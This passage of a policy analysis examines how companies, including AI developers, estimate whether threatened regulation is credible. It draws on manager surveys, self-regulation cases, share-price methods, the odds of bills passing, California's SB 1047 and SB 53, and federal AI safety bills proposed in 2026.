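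The evidence has several gaps. A company that appoints a climate manager may have been planning to disclose more anyway. Many of the companies owned no power plants, so they must have been responding to the threat of wider climate rules or to something else. International climate diplomacy intensified in 2014 and 2015 and may have affected American companies differently from foreign ones. Above all, a higher disclosure score does not mean lower emissions.

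Hsueh argues that companies will act early on climate change only if regulation is credible and stable. Her comparison of American and foreign companies cannot establish this, because the American companies were already disclosing about as much as the foreign ones before the EPA proposed any rules.

### An experiment with AI regulation

None of these threats was randomly assigned to companies. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, did randomise information about regulation, but they measured only what managers said they would do. They surveyed American managers through an online panel in August 2019. The final sample was 1,245 managers in healthcare, retail and wholesale, and the automotive and transport industries, after excluding non-managers, people at businesses with fewer than 50 employees and inattentive respondents.

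About a fifth of the managers formed a control group. They read that businesses should think about bias, safety, privacy and transparency in AI, with no mention of regulation. The others read about one of four kinds of law or regulation:

- **A general AI bill.** The Algorithmic Accountability Act, introduced in Congress that April, would make firms disclose how they built and used AI systems and report the systems' effects to a government agency.
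- **The industry's own regulator.** Healthcare managers read that the Food and Drug Administration aimed to approve AI products before sale. Retail managers read that the Federal Trade Commission would probably require them to assess and disclose the effects of their AI. Automotive managers read that the road safety regulator preferred voluntary guidance and wanted to remove barriers to innovation.
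- **Existing law.** Firms could already be liable for negligent uses of AI or for discrimination in hiring.
- **A privacy law.** The California Consumer Privacy Act would take effect in January 2020, and other states would probably pass similar laws.

The managers then reported how many business processes they would use AI in over the next year, how they would divide an AI budget, and how much various ethical issues mattered to them. On average, they planned to use AI in 3.4 processes and spend 14.6% of the budget on strategy. The table shows how each group differed from the control group.

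| Information shown | Processes using AI | Budget share for AI strategy | Issues that gained importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI bill | Down 0.55 (16%) | Up 3 points | Safety |
| Industry regulator | No significant change | Up 2.2 points | Safety, bias, transparency |
| Existing law | Down slightly more than for the bill | Up 2.7 points | Safety, privacy |
| Privacy law | Down, after adjusting for differences between managers and firms | No change | Safety, privacy |

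The extra money for strategy came mainly from the budgets for training current employees and buying AI software from outside suppliers. Managers who read about existing law or the privacy law also planned to hire more managers. Lee and colleagues describe this as regulation making firms "think".

Retail managers cut their planned AI use by 23% to 28%, depending on which information about regulation they read, but planned use did not change significantly in the automotive group. Most of the overall decline came from firms with revenue below $10 million, which have less money to spend on compliance. Healthcare managers planned to file more AI patents after reading about regulation, while retail managers who read about the general bill planned to file fewer.

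*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, presents the main result as a trade-off in which managers informed about AI regulation cared more about ethical issues but intended to adopt less AI. The Brookings Institution summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, adds that not all the effects on ethical concern were statistically significant and stresses that the study measured intentions rather than behaviour. It costs managers nothing to say in a survey that safety matters, so those who say it may still not delay a profitable product if doing so would be expensive.

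Another limitation is that the experiment did not vary how credible the regulatory threat was. Most of the texts about new rules said that they would take effect in 2020. In reality, the general bill had only just been introduced, and it was still a proposal three years later. We therefore cannot learn from the experiment how managers would respond to a bill they thought had, say, a 15% chance of becoming a binding rule.

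Reminding managers of laws already in force reduced their planned use of AI at least as much as describing the bill did, which also makes it hard to attribute the effects to the prospect of a new rule. Some managers may have been reacting to the thought of being sued.

The bill's sponsors wanted companies to examine and disclose the effects of their AI systems. Managers who read about the bill planned to use less AI and spend more on strategy, which may or may not produce the safeguards the sponsors wanted. The survey covered companies that use AI, which can cut back more easily than frontier developers, whose main business is building it.

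### Do firms keep the promises that threats produce?

A threat may produce a promise rather than an immediate change in conduct. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether American industrial facilities kept their promises to police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when no explicit threat of sanctions had prompted the promise. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

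At least two things could explain why promises made under threat were less reliable. The threat may have weakened managers' commitment by turning something they might have valued into a concession. Or it may have drawn promises from reluctant companies that would otherwise have made none. In the second case, the threat could still have done some good, since a poorly kept promise may be better than no promise.

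Short and Toffel studied threats to punish companies under an existing law. A threat to pass a new law may work differently, because legislators can revive the bill if a company breaks its promise, provided they find out and still have the votes. If the finding also applies to threats of new legislation, an official who uses one to win a pledge should put at least as much effort into checking that the company keeps it as into obtaining it, and should be wary of counting the pledge itself as success.

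Hollywood's early self-regulation shows that firms can adopt rules under threat of regulation without following them. In *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie recount how American film companies founded a trade association in 1922, largely to forestall censorship. Producers mostly ignored its guidelines. Over a hundred bills for stricter regulation appeared in 44 states, and the association adopted a tougher code in 1930, but enforcement stayed loose until a Catholic organisation threatened boycotts and the association introduced fines of $25,000. By 1945, 95% of American films were made under its oversight.

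### What happened in other media and technology industries?

Cusumano and colleagues use several cases, including the film industry, to ask when technology platforms might regulate themselves. The clearest success was in video games. At a Senate hearing in 1993, a senator warned that Congress would police the industry if it could not police itself. Joseph Lieberman then introduced a bill to create a government ratings commission and said he would push it through unless the companies acted first. The companies set up their own ratings board, which can fine companies up to $1 million for submitting misleading material. In 2009 the Federal Trade Commission judged the video game industry's code the strongest of those in the three entertainment industries it had examined.

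Ratings cost the games companies relatively little because they could still sell violent games with a label. Cigarette companies faced a much more expensive demand. Their voluntary limits on advertising in the 1960s had little effect, and the average teenager still saw more than 100 cigarette advertisements a month. When federal regulators began to consider a ban, the companies offered to stop all broadcast advertising in return for immunity from antitrust law. Congress banned the advertisements anyway, and they disappeared from television in 1971. By the time the companies acted, legislators were already close to getting the rule they wanted and had little reason to accept the offer.

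Airlines also resisted change. In the early 1980s a few airlines owned the computer systems that travel agents used for bookings, and those systems listed the owners' flights first. The owners kept this arrangement until regulators wrote rules against it, because giving it up would have lost them customers. In 1988 they were still getting a disproportionate share of bookings.

Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about online auctions rose from 107 in 1997 to about 11,000 in 1999. That year the auction site eBay improved its system for rating users, added insurance and tightened its penalties for dishonest bidders. Cusumano and colleagues count this as a successful attempt to forestall regulation. But it is weak evidence that a threat of regulation caused the change, because they also report that federal lawmakers generally opposed regulating the new industry. Buyers' fear of fraud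 would have been reason enough for eBay to act.

The best figures come from the European Union, where Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission in 2016 on a voluntary code against illegal hate speech. Organisations across the EU regularly tested whether the companies were following it. The share of content judged illegal that the platforms removed rose from 28% in 2016 to 71% in 2020. The tests may have contributed to this rise, as Short and Toffel's results on surveillance would predict. As with cigarette advertising, partial compliance did not prevent legislation. The Commission still found the companies' explanations to users inadequate, and in December 2020 it proposed the Digital Services Act.

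Cusumano and his co-authors conclude that self-regulation combined with a credible threat of government regulation may work best. They call their sample small and exploratory, and they deliberately picked older industries with a few similar firms, where earlier research suggested self-regulation was more likely to succeed. The cases also involved several pressures at once, such as boycotts and lawsuits. The cases are more useful for showing how threats can work than for estimating how often they do. Companies acted most readily when the concession left their business model intact.

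### How researchers measure what firms expect

To find out whether credibility matters, researchers need to know how likely a firm thought the rule was, and managers rarely say. Share prices offer indirect evidence. Suppose a company would be worth V without a rule and would lose L if the rule came. If investors put the chance of the rule at p, then

value of the company = V − p·L

and when only the probability changes,

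change in value = −L × change in p

A fall in the share price can mean that investors think the rule is more likely, or that they expect it to be more expensive. We can't tell which from the 52.3% fall in drug shares alone.

A prediction market can help separate a bill's probability of passing from its expected cost to a company. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price of a contract that pays $1 if the bill passes is a rough estimate of that probability. Suppose the price falls from 50 cents to 40 cents on a day when the company's shares rise by 2% relative to the stock market. If nothing else affected the shares, the 10-point fall in probability raised the company's value by 2%, which implies that investors expect the bill to cost the company about 20% of its value if it passes. If the shares later fell by 3% after a committee vote, and the bill's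 expected cost had not changed, its probability would have risen by about 15 points.

In *Using a Free Permit Rule to Forecast the Marginal Abatement Cost of Proposed Climate Policy* (2017), Kyle Meng used this approach to study the Waxman-Markey climate bill, which passed the House in 2009 but never passed the Senate. The bill would have made companies hold tradable permits for their carbon emissions, with free permits for industries above a cut-off. Meng compared the share returns of companies on either side of the cut-off and adjusted them for the bill's changing odds in a prediction market. He estimated that investors expected a permit to cost between $5 and $19 per ton of carbon dioxide.

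This method still measures the beliefs of investors, who may know less than the company's lobbyists about a bill's prospects. Prediction markets with few traders can also be unreliable. And the contract has to describe the event that worries the company. A market on whether any climate law will pass, for example, is of limited use to a firm that fears one clause.

*Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Shen, 2025) used transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with financial analysts, to measure how much each company and its analysts talked about AI. In the ten days after President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, shares in the fifth of companies whose calls discussed AI most lagged shares in the fifth whose calls discussed it least by 1.84%, after adjusting for market movements. The gap shrank when Shen left out the largest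 companies, so investors seem to have expected the order to hurt those companies most.

For comparison, the companies that talked most about AI did 1.49% better after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Neither the 2016 nor the 2020 presidential election produced a significant difference. This suggests that investors were reacting to news about AI regulation in particular, although other news in the same ten days may have contributed. The order was also already in place, rather than just a threat. The study covers only share prices, so it doesn't show whether any company changed its products or safety practices.

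Researchers can also look at the annual filings in which listed American companies must describe their main risks. Shen found some that discussed uncertainty about AI regulation. A general warning reveals little, because mentioning almost any risk helps protect a company if shareholders later sue. A filing is more informative when the company names a bill, estimates its cost or changes its wording after a committee vote. Executives' statements on earnings calls need similar caution, since complaining about regulation can be a form of lobbying.

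These methods are harder to apply to frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout 2025, so neither had a public share price that a bill could move. Google and Microsoft were publicly traded, but a rule on frontier models would affect only part of their business, and the effect of even a large change in the rule's probability might be hard to separate from the effects of other news on their shares.

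## What do pending bills and their sponsors tell a firm?

A pending bill's text, sponsors and progress through committee are public. A firm can use this information to estimate the chance of enactment, the first probability in the chain. It can start with how often bills become law.

### How often bills become law

Members of Congress introduce more than 10,000 pieces of legislation in a session and enact less than 5% of them, according to *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018). The 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, passed 274 laws, by the count of Legis1, a news service that covers Congress. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) reported that no Congress since at least the 1980s had passed so few. Members had already introduced 11,877 bills by late March 2024, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact,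 so at most about 2.3% became law.

Only 42 of those bills had become law by that date, so more than four-fifths of the session's laws came in its last nine months. A firm should therefore not dismiss a bill just because it has not advanced for a year.

State legislatures pass a much larger share of their bills, above 30% on average according to Eidelman and his co-authors, but the states differ widely. Fewer than 15% of bills reach a vote of the full chamber in New Jersey and Massachusetts, compared with 75% in Colorado and Arkansas.

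AI bills pass at a lower rate than that average. State legislators introduced 1,134 in 2025 and enacted 131, about 12%. The figures come from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association wants one federal law in place of many state ones, so it has a reason to emphasize the number of bills. The rate for AI bills may be lower partly because much other state legislation is routine and unopposed.

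Neither rate quite measures how likely a firm is to face a given rule, because several bills may propose the same one. If five legislators each introduce a version of a rule and one version passes, the rule becomes law even though 80% of the bills failed. Counting bills also gives a law that commissions a study the same weight as one that bans a product.

### Why an introduction reveals so little

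Introducing a bill takes a legislator almost no effort. In the 118th Congress, the average House member sponsored nearly 23 bills, while the House produced less than one law for every two members (Volden and Wiseman 2025, *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*). A firm that knows only that a bill has been introduced therefore has little evidence that either of Halfteck's conditions holds.

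Adding a name to someone else's bill is just as cheap. *A Network-Based Measure of Cosponsorship Influence on Bill Passing* (2024) notes that co-sponsors can claim credit if a bill passes and face no real consequences if it fails. At least 88% of House bills had co-sponsors in every year from 2009 to 2018. A feature that nearly all bills share cannot help much in picking out the successful ones, and a formula shows how little:

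P(law | feature) = P(law) × P(feature | law) ÷ P(feature)

Suppose 2% of bills become law and 88% have co-sponsors. Even if every successful bill had a co-sponsor, learning that a bill has one would raise its chance of becoming law only from 2% to about 2.3%.

Rarer events are more informative. Of the 172,000 federal bills in Eidelman and his colleagues' data, 23,000, or about 13%, passed their first chamber or received a recorded vote there. Every law has to get that far, so learning that a bill has done so raises its chance of becoming law from 2% to about 15%, or from 4% to about 30% in a Congress that enacts more bills.

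### Who is sponsoring the bill?

Volden and Wiseman give every member of Congress a score based on how many bills the member sponsors, how far those bills advance and how substantial they are. The average score in each chamber is 1. In the House of the 118th Congress, members of the minority party averaged 0.55, members of the majority 1.44 and committee chairs 2.47. The gaps were smaller in the Senate, where the same groups averaged 0.88, 1.11 and 1.51.

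Party matters more for a House bill than for a Senate bill. The advantage of chairing a committee has shrunk. In the 118th Congress, chairs had an average of 1.05 of their own bills become law, the lowest figure since the data begin in 1973. Volden and Wiseman attribute the decline to reforms in the 1990s that moved power from committees to party leaders.

A bill can become a more credible threat when its sponsor gains power. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, when Democrats were the House minority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that his colleagues elected him to the party's fourth-ranking House post in November. From January he will help set the agenda of a Democratic House. The bill's text has not changed, but a developer should now take it more seriously.

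Even the most successful legislators see most of their bills fail. The table gives the records of several whom Volden and Wiseman rank highly:

| Legislator in the 118th Congress | Bills sponsored | Became law on their own | Largely absorbed into other laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Graves, House committee chair | 17 | 4 | 3 |
| Gary Peters, Senate committee chair | 152 | 15 | 10 |
| John Cornyn, Senate minority | 107 | 7 | 12 |
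| Ted Cruz, Senate minority | 132 | 3 | 3 |
| Don Bacon, House majority, no chair | 59 | 0 | 11 or 12 |
| Joaquin Castro, House minority | 30 | 0 | 10 |

Amy Klobuchar ranked third among Senate Democrats, yet only three of her 116 bills became law on their own, a rate barely above that for Congress as a whole. A good record is better evidence about a sponsor's best bill than about the average one. The kind of bill a sponsor has passed also matters. Senator Mike Rounds, who ranked fifth among Republicans, had two stand-alone laws, but both named post offices, so they are little evidence of whether he could pass a bill that an industry opposed.

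### Co-sponsors, hearings and must-pass bills

The number of co-sponsors predicts little about whether a bill will become law, but their party is more useful. Every bill Peters sponsored that became law, apart from those naming post offices, had at least one Republican co-sponsor. Volden and Wiseman cite research finding that legislators who work with the other party get more done, even when their own party is in the majority.

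The GUARD Act, the chatbot bill that preceded Character.AI's announcement, had four Republican and eight Democratic co-sponsors by April 2026. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) called it the AI bill most likely to become law. A unanimous committee vote later in April gave that prediction some support, but the bill still needed time on the Senate floor.

A scheduled hearing is a stronger signal than a bill's introduction because committees have time for only a few bills. A committee vote to approve the bill is stronger still, since members have to take a position on its text. Neither guarantees a vote of the full chamber. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026 and that none had reached the floor by mid-September. They had started as parts of one 269-page draft,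 which its drafters split up because as many as eight committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it. Such overlapping claims can stall a broad bill even when nobody strongly opposes it.

Many proposals become law inside another bill. Legislators try to attach their own measures to the annual defence authorisation and to spending bills, which Congress passes because the government depends on them. Bacon and Castro passed nothing in their own names, but each placed the text of about ten bills in other laws. A firm that tracked only the progress of their bills would have missed all of these provisions. Senator Joni Ernst also placed part of her AI ACCORD Act of 2024 in another law.

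A measure attached to a larger bill usually has to fit that bill's subject. Nearly all the bills that Cornyn attached concerned defence and national security. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how legislators in late 2026 were trying to add chip export limits to the defence bill, with the support of both parties' House leaders. A chipmaker had good reason to watch that bill. A general safety law for AI models would fit the defence bill less well and would probably meet more objections.

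Researchers have tried to combine such clues in statistical models. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2016) uses the text of federal bills along with facts such as the sponsor's party and role on the committee. Eidelman and colleagues trained models on about a million state bills to predict which would reach the floor, using only information available when the bills were introduced. Their models were on average 18% more accurate than always guessing the most common outcome in each state. Including the wording of a bill's title and description made the predictions more accurate than using the sponsor and committee alone.

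These are correlations. Effective legislators may choose bills that would have passed anyway, so recruiting a Republican co-sponsor will not necessarily improve a bill's chances by as much as the averages suggest. That is a problem for advocates, but a firm that only wants a forecast can still use the correlations. If party leaders want a bill, it is likely to attract co-sponsors from both parties and get a hearing, so a forecaster who treats these as independent evidence that it will pass will count the same support twice and be overconfident.

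### SB 1047 as a sequence of signals

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature, which his party controlled. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to assess the risks of these models, adopt reasonable safeguards and undergo outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

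Opponents took the bill seriously from the start. Within weeks, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected in *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) that the bill would hold back AI development and that other states often follow California. Few organisations publish objections to a bill they expect to fail in committee.

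The next signal was that Wiener accepted amendments that weakened his bill. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pressed for changes, and that legislators made it clear that a company would be punished only if its model harmed the public. Accepting the changes showed that Wiener was trying to pass a bill, because a sponsor who wants only publicity has no need to compromise.

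Both chambers passed the bill by the end of August. Developers then lobbied the one person who could still stop it, Governor Gavin Newsom:

- **OpenAI** urged him not to sign. It argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that businesses might leave California.
- **Anthropic** neither supported nor opposed the final text outright, but told him that the state should have some framework for AI.
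- **Elon Musk**, whose company xAI develops the Grok chatbot, called it a "tough call" and supported the bill.

Politicians were also divided. Nancy Pelosi, a former House speaker from Wiener's party and city, opposed the bill. Newsom gave no hint of his decision, according to Myrow's *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, a radio report from the weeks when the bill was on the governor's desk. By then SB 1047 had cleared almost every obstacle that stops other bills, and whether it became law depended on Newsom's view of it.

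Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before the deadline. He objected that the bill would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" so long as a large system performed them. He wanted a law aimed at AI in high-risk settings. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were in California. But he wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He asked a group of experts to advise on new guardrails. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had campaigned against SB 1047 and ran an AI company.

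SB 1047 produced no obvious change in safety practice while it was pending. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company manages extreme risks, dates from 2023. Wiener defended the bill by arguing that it matched voluntary commitments OpenAI and others had already made. OpenAI's opposition suggests that it saw a large difference between a promise it could revise and a duty the state's attorney general could enforce in court.

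### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The expert group recommended an approach that it called "trust but verify". Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around disclosure, and Newsom signed it about a year after his veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The two bills differ most in what they ask of developers:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (enacted in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those costing over $100 million to train | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
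| Main duty | Test models and adopt reasonable safeguards | Publish a safety framework and report on how it was followed |
| Outside checks | Third-party audits | Reports of critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | No equivalent ban |
| Penalties | Lawsuits by the attorney general over harm | Fines for breaking the developer's own published commitments |

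Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, while it was still before the legislature. The company welcomed the move away from the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and said the new requirements would formalise what it and many rivals already did. The law would therefore require little change from Anthropic, and it would prevent competitors from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. The endorsement still helped Wiener, because an industry cannot easily argue that a rule is unworkable when one of its leading firms supports it.

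Many other developers and trade groups continued to oppose SB 53, along with a similar New York bill, the RAISE Act, according to Stateline, a news service that covers state governments. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association said that SB 53 had the same faults that led to the veto of SB 1047. Newsom evidently disagreed, so a firm that relied on its trade association to predict his decision would have made a poor forecast.

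Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that under both laws' definitions, a "catastrophic risk" must involve harm from a single incident. Illinois has since adopted a frontier safety law too. Once one large state has passed a law, legislators elsewhere can copy its text, and developers find it harder to claim that they cannot comply.

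Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework that covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risk of losing control of a model. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that can go further than the law. Anthropic published the framework to comply with a law that had already been enacted, so the framework is not evidence of an inducement effect. But Anthropic argued that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning such practices as competition grew.

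### What should a firm have concluded from the veto?

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, a developer could reasonably have believed that California would not pass strong AI rules. The industry had lobbied hard against the bill, and any sponsor who tried again would face the same governor. Newsom had emphasised how many AI companies were based in the state, and he had chosen an opponent of the bill to help lead his expert group.

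A developer could also have expected a narrower bill to follow. Politicians who veto popular bills often express sympathy for the bills' aims, so Newsom's statement that safety protocols were necessary was weak evidence by itself. Setting up the expert group was stronger evidence, because he had publicly asked for recommendations and would have had to explain why if he then ignored them. This is the kind of commitment Schelling describes. Newsom had also signed 17 other AI bills in the preceding weeks, so he was plainly not opposed to regulating AI. Wiener was still in the legislature and still wanted a law.

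California passed SB 53 within a year, so developers that had stopped expecting any law were wrong. But the law dropped the earlier proposals for an audit requirement and a ban on releasing dangerous models, so developers that had stopped worrying about those provisions in California were right, at least for now.

Newsom's stated reasons were a better guide to how demanding the next law would be than to which models it would cover. He had asked for rules based on where people use AI, but SB 53 still selects models by the computing power used to train them. He accepted this once the duties were lighter, which suggests that he cared more about the burden on developers than about which models the law covered.

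The veto lowered the expected cost of the rule (K) and probably raised the chance of some rule passing (p). Suppose, for illustration, that before the veto a developer saw a 40% chance of a rule that would cost it $100 million, and that afterward it saw a 5% chance of such a rule and a 60% chance of a disclosure law that would cost it $10 million. Its expected cost would have fallen from $40 million to $11 million. It would have had much less reason to spend money on preventing a law and more reason to start preparing for one.

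### A bill that passed the tests and still failed

Judging by its sponsors and committee votes, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act looked more likely to pass than almost any AI bill has since. Klobuchar and the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in October 2021. It would have stopped the largest online platforms from favouring their own products over those of businesses that depend on the platforms. Klobuchar belonged to the majority party and chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, while Grassley was the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee. That committee approved the bill by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022, and a House committee had already approved a similar one.

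The bill never reached the floor of either chamber. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, did not schedule a vote, and the bill lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2023. A forecaster who had counted its favourable signs would have been far too confident, because they all concerned the committee stage. The decisive choice was Schumer's, and he was not one of the bill's sponsors.

Companies learned less from the failure of Klobuchar's bill than from the veto of SB 1047. The California legislature's vote showed that a majority supported SB 1047, and the governor had to explain why he rejected it. Senators never had to take a public position on Klobuchar's bill. Some may have been content to let it die without a vote, but firms could not tell how many, so they could conclude either that it had been close to passing or that it had never had a chance.

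The case suggests that a firm should give particular weight to a bill backed by the person who schedules floor votes. In September 2026 WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed a planned AI safety bill from Klobuchar, Cruz and John Thune, then the majority leader. Thune's backing made the bill a more credible threat than several more co-sponsors would have, because he could schedule the vote. That advantage lasts only until January 2027, when his party loses its majority.

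### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two demanding federal proposals appeared within days of each other at the end of 2026. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Both proposals and a revised House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares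 the three.

The tests that Klobuchar's bill passed give a sobering picture of both:

| | American Innovation and Choice Online Act, early 2022 | MONITOR Act, December 2026 | SAFE AI Act, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' position | Majority party, with a subcommittee chair | Minority party until January | Two minority Democrats, one majority Republican |
| Support from the other party | Senior Republican on the committee | None | One Republican |
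| Progress | Approved by committee, 16–6 | Just introduced | Not yet introduced |

The session ends in early January, so the MONITOR Act will almost certainly lapse. Its introduction is best understood as an opening position for the next Congress, when Schiff's party will control both chambers. Schiff joined the Senate only in December 2024, so he has little record there, but he does seem to want the law itself. In October he argued that competition makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Developers therefore have reason to expect him to persist even if their behaviour improves.

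In March 2026 he was also considering attaching limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance to the must-pass defence bill, according to an Axios report republished by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). The MONITOR Act would be harder to attach, because it regulates commercial products and creates a licensing system. But Hashim and colleagues observe that it would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles new models. To that extent it would burden developers less than its wording suggests, and they might fight it less hard.

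The SAFE AI Act has the broader support, but Maloy is only one Republican and her party will be in the minority from January. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were seeking comments from experts and working with the committees responsible (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This is a sensible way to build a coalition, and it means the text will change. If SB 1047 is any guide, the most expensive provisions are the most likely to be cut.

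Timing also affects how much of a threat the draft poses. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other provisions would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed it at the end of 2027, developers would not face most of the duties until mid-2029.

WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reported that legislators had not agreed by early December on which ideas could make it into a final law, and President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry. It probably makes more sense for a developer to estimate the odds of each provision than of each bill. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure and third-party audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. A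 developer could reasonably consider these much more likely to become law than limits on capability growth, which only the SAFE AI Act draft contains. New Republican sponsors, or a hearing on such limits scheduled by a committee chair in 2027, would be good reasons to revise that view.

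## How much do public concern and party control change the odds?

A legislator decides how hard to push a bill partly by guessing how voters will react. Most opinion polls are a poor guide to that reaction because they measure which side people take. A firm has more reason to watch salience, meaning how much attention and weight people give the issue.

Suppose 70% of voters favour a rule, 30% oppose it, and a senator is thinking of blocking it. If 1% of each side would change their vote over the issue, she loses 0.7 points of support by blocking it and gains 0.3, a net loss of 0.4 points that industry donations might offset. If 10% of each side would change their vote, she loses 4 points, enough to decide a close election. But if 5% of opponents would switch and only 1% of supporters, perhaps because many opponents work in the industry, she gains 0.8 points by blocking a rule that most voters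 want.

### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper built a theory of business power on this difference. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, he compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Takeovers cause layoffs, but the public rarely pays attention to takeover rules, so parties and legislatures largely stay away and managers have great influence. The closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

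When few people are watching, companies benefit from their expertise, their place in elite networks and the expert committees to which governments hand technical questions, according to *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021). Firms appoint many of the committee members, and some members are company managers. Governor Newsom's response to SB 1047 partly fits this pattern, since he vetoed a much-publicised bill and asked for advice from a group that the head of an AI company helped to lead.

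The public can follow only a few issues at a time, so groups with less money win mainly by drawing media coverage to their issue. They can still lose with that coverage. Swiss voters rejected an inheritance tax after business associations united against it and persuaded the public that it would destroy small and medium-sized firms. But Swiss business was also united on immigration and executive pay, and lost votes on both.

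Companies are weaker in a public fight when they disagree with one another. When large British banks realised after the financial crisis that the government would impose structural reforms, each fought for terms that suited its own business. AI developers are divided too. For example, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while others opposed it.

Culpepper worries that news outlets increasingly cover different stories for different audiences. An issue can then get close attention from one party's voters and almost none from the other's. A firm facing a law that needs votes from both parties should therefore check which voters are paying attention as well as how many.

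### Oil companies on the evening news

Heating-oil prices in the late 1970s are evidence that firms respond to public attention. *Media, Political Pressure, and the Firm* (Erfle and McMillan, 1990) compared major American oil companies with less visible ones and found that television coverage of the 1979 oil crisis influenced the two groups' relative prices for home heating oil but not for residual fuel oil, which is sold mainly to industry and power plants. A general change in the major companies' costs would probably have affected both products. *Testing the Regulatory Threat Hypothesis* (Erfle, McMillan and Grofman, 1989) compared American oil companies with foreign ones and argued that the American companies held prices down to make government action less likely.

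Erfle, McMillan and Grofman (1990), in *Regulation via Threats*, then asked what made the threat credible. They used television coverage of different topics to measure three influences:

- how intensely the public was demanding action against the industry;
- how many other issues were competing for legislators' attention;
- whether the industry could blame somebody else.

Large, visible oil companies restrained their prices when media coverage of the industry was extensive. They showed less restraint when the government was busy with other issues or when they could blame rising prices on instability in the Middle East.

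The second result suggests that executives were thinking about legislators, because customers have little reason to mind a price increase less when Congress is busy. But the companies may have been protecting their reputation with customers, since news about other issues may distract customers too. The measure also captures what broadcasters chose to cover, rather than what executives believed.

Public anger threatens AI companies less when Congress has a full agenda. The new Congress will also have to deal with a war with Iran, the cost of living and investigations of the Trump administration. An AI company that can plausibly blame an ageing power grid for higher electricity bills may have an excuse like the one the oil companies had.

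### What did the polls measure?

Most Americans were uneasy about AI before the November 2026 elections. In a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by the survey centre AP-NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In an October survey cited by a National Law Review guide for companies, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI.

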